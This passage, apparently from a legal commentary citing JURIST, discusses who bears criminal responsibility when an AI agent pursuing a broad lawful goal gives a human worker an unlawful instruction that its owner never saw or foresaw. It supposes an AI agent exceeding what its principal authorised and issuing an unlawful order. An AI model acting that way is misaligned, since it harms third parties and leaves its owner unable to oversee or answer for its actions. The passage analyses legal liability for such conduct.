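Criminal responsibility is hardest to assign, because it generally depends on what a person intended, knew or recklessly ignored. A client who tells an agent to arrange a burglary intends a burglary. But an agent with a broad, lawful goal may give a worker an unlawful instruction that the agent's owner never saw and couldn't have predicted, and whose purpose the worker doesn't know. JURIST doubts that existing law settles who is responsible in such a case.
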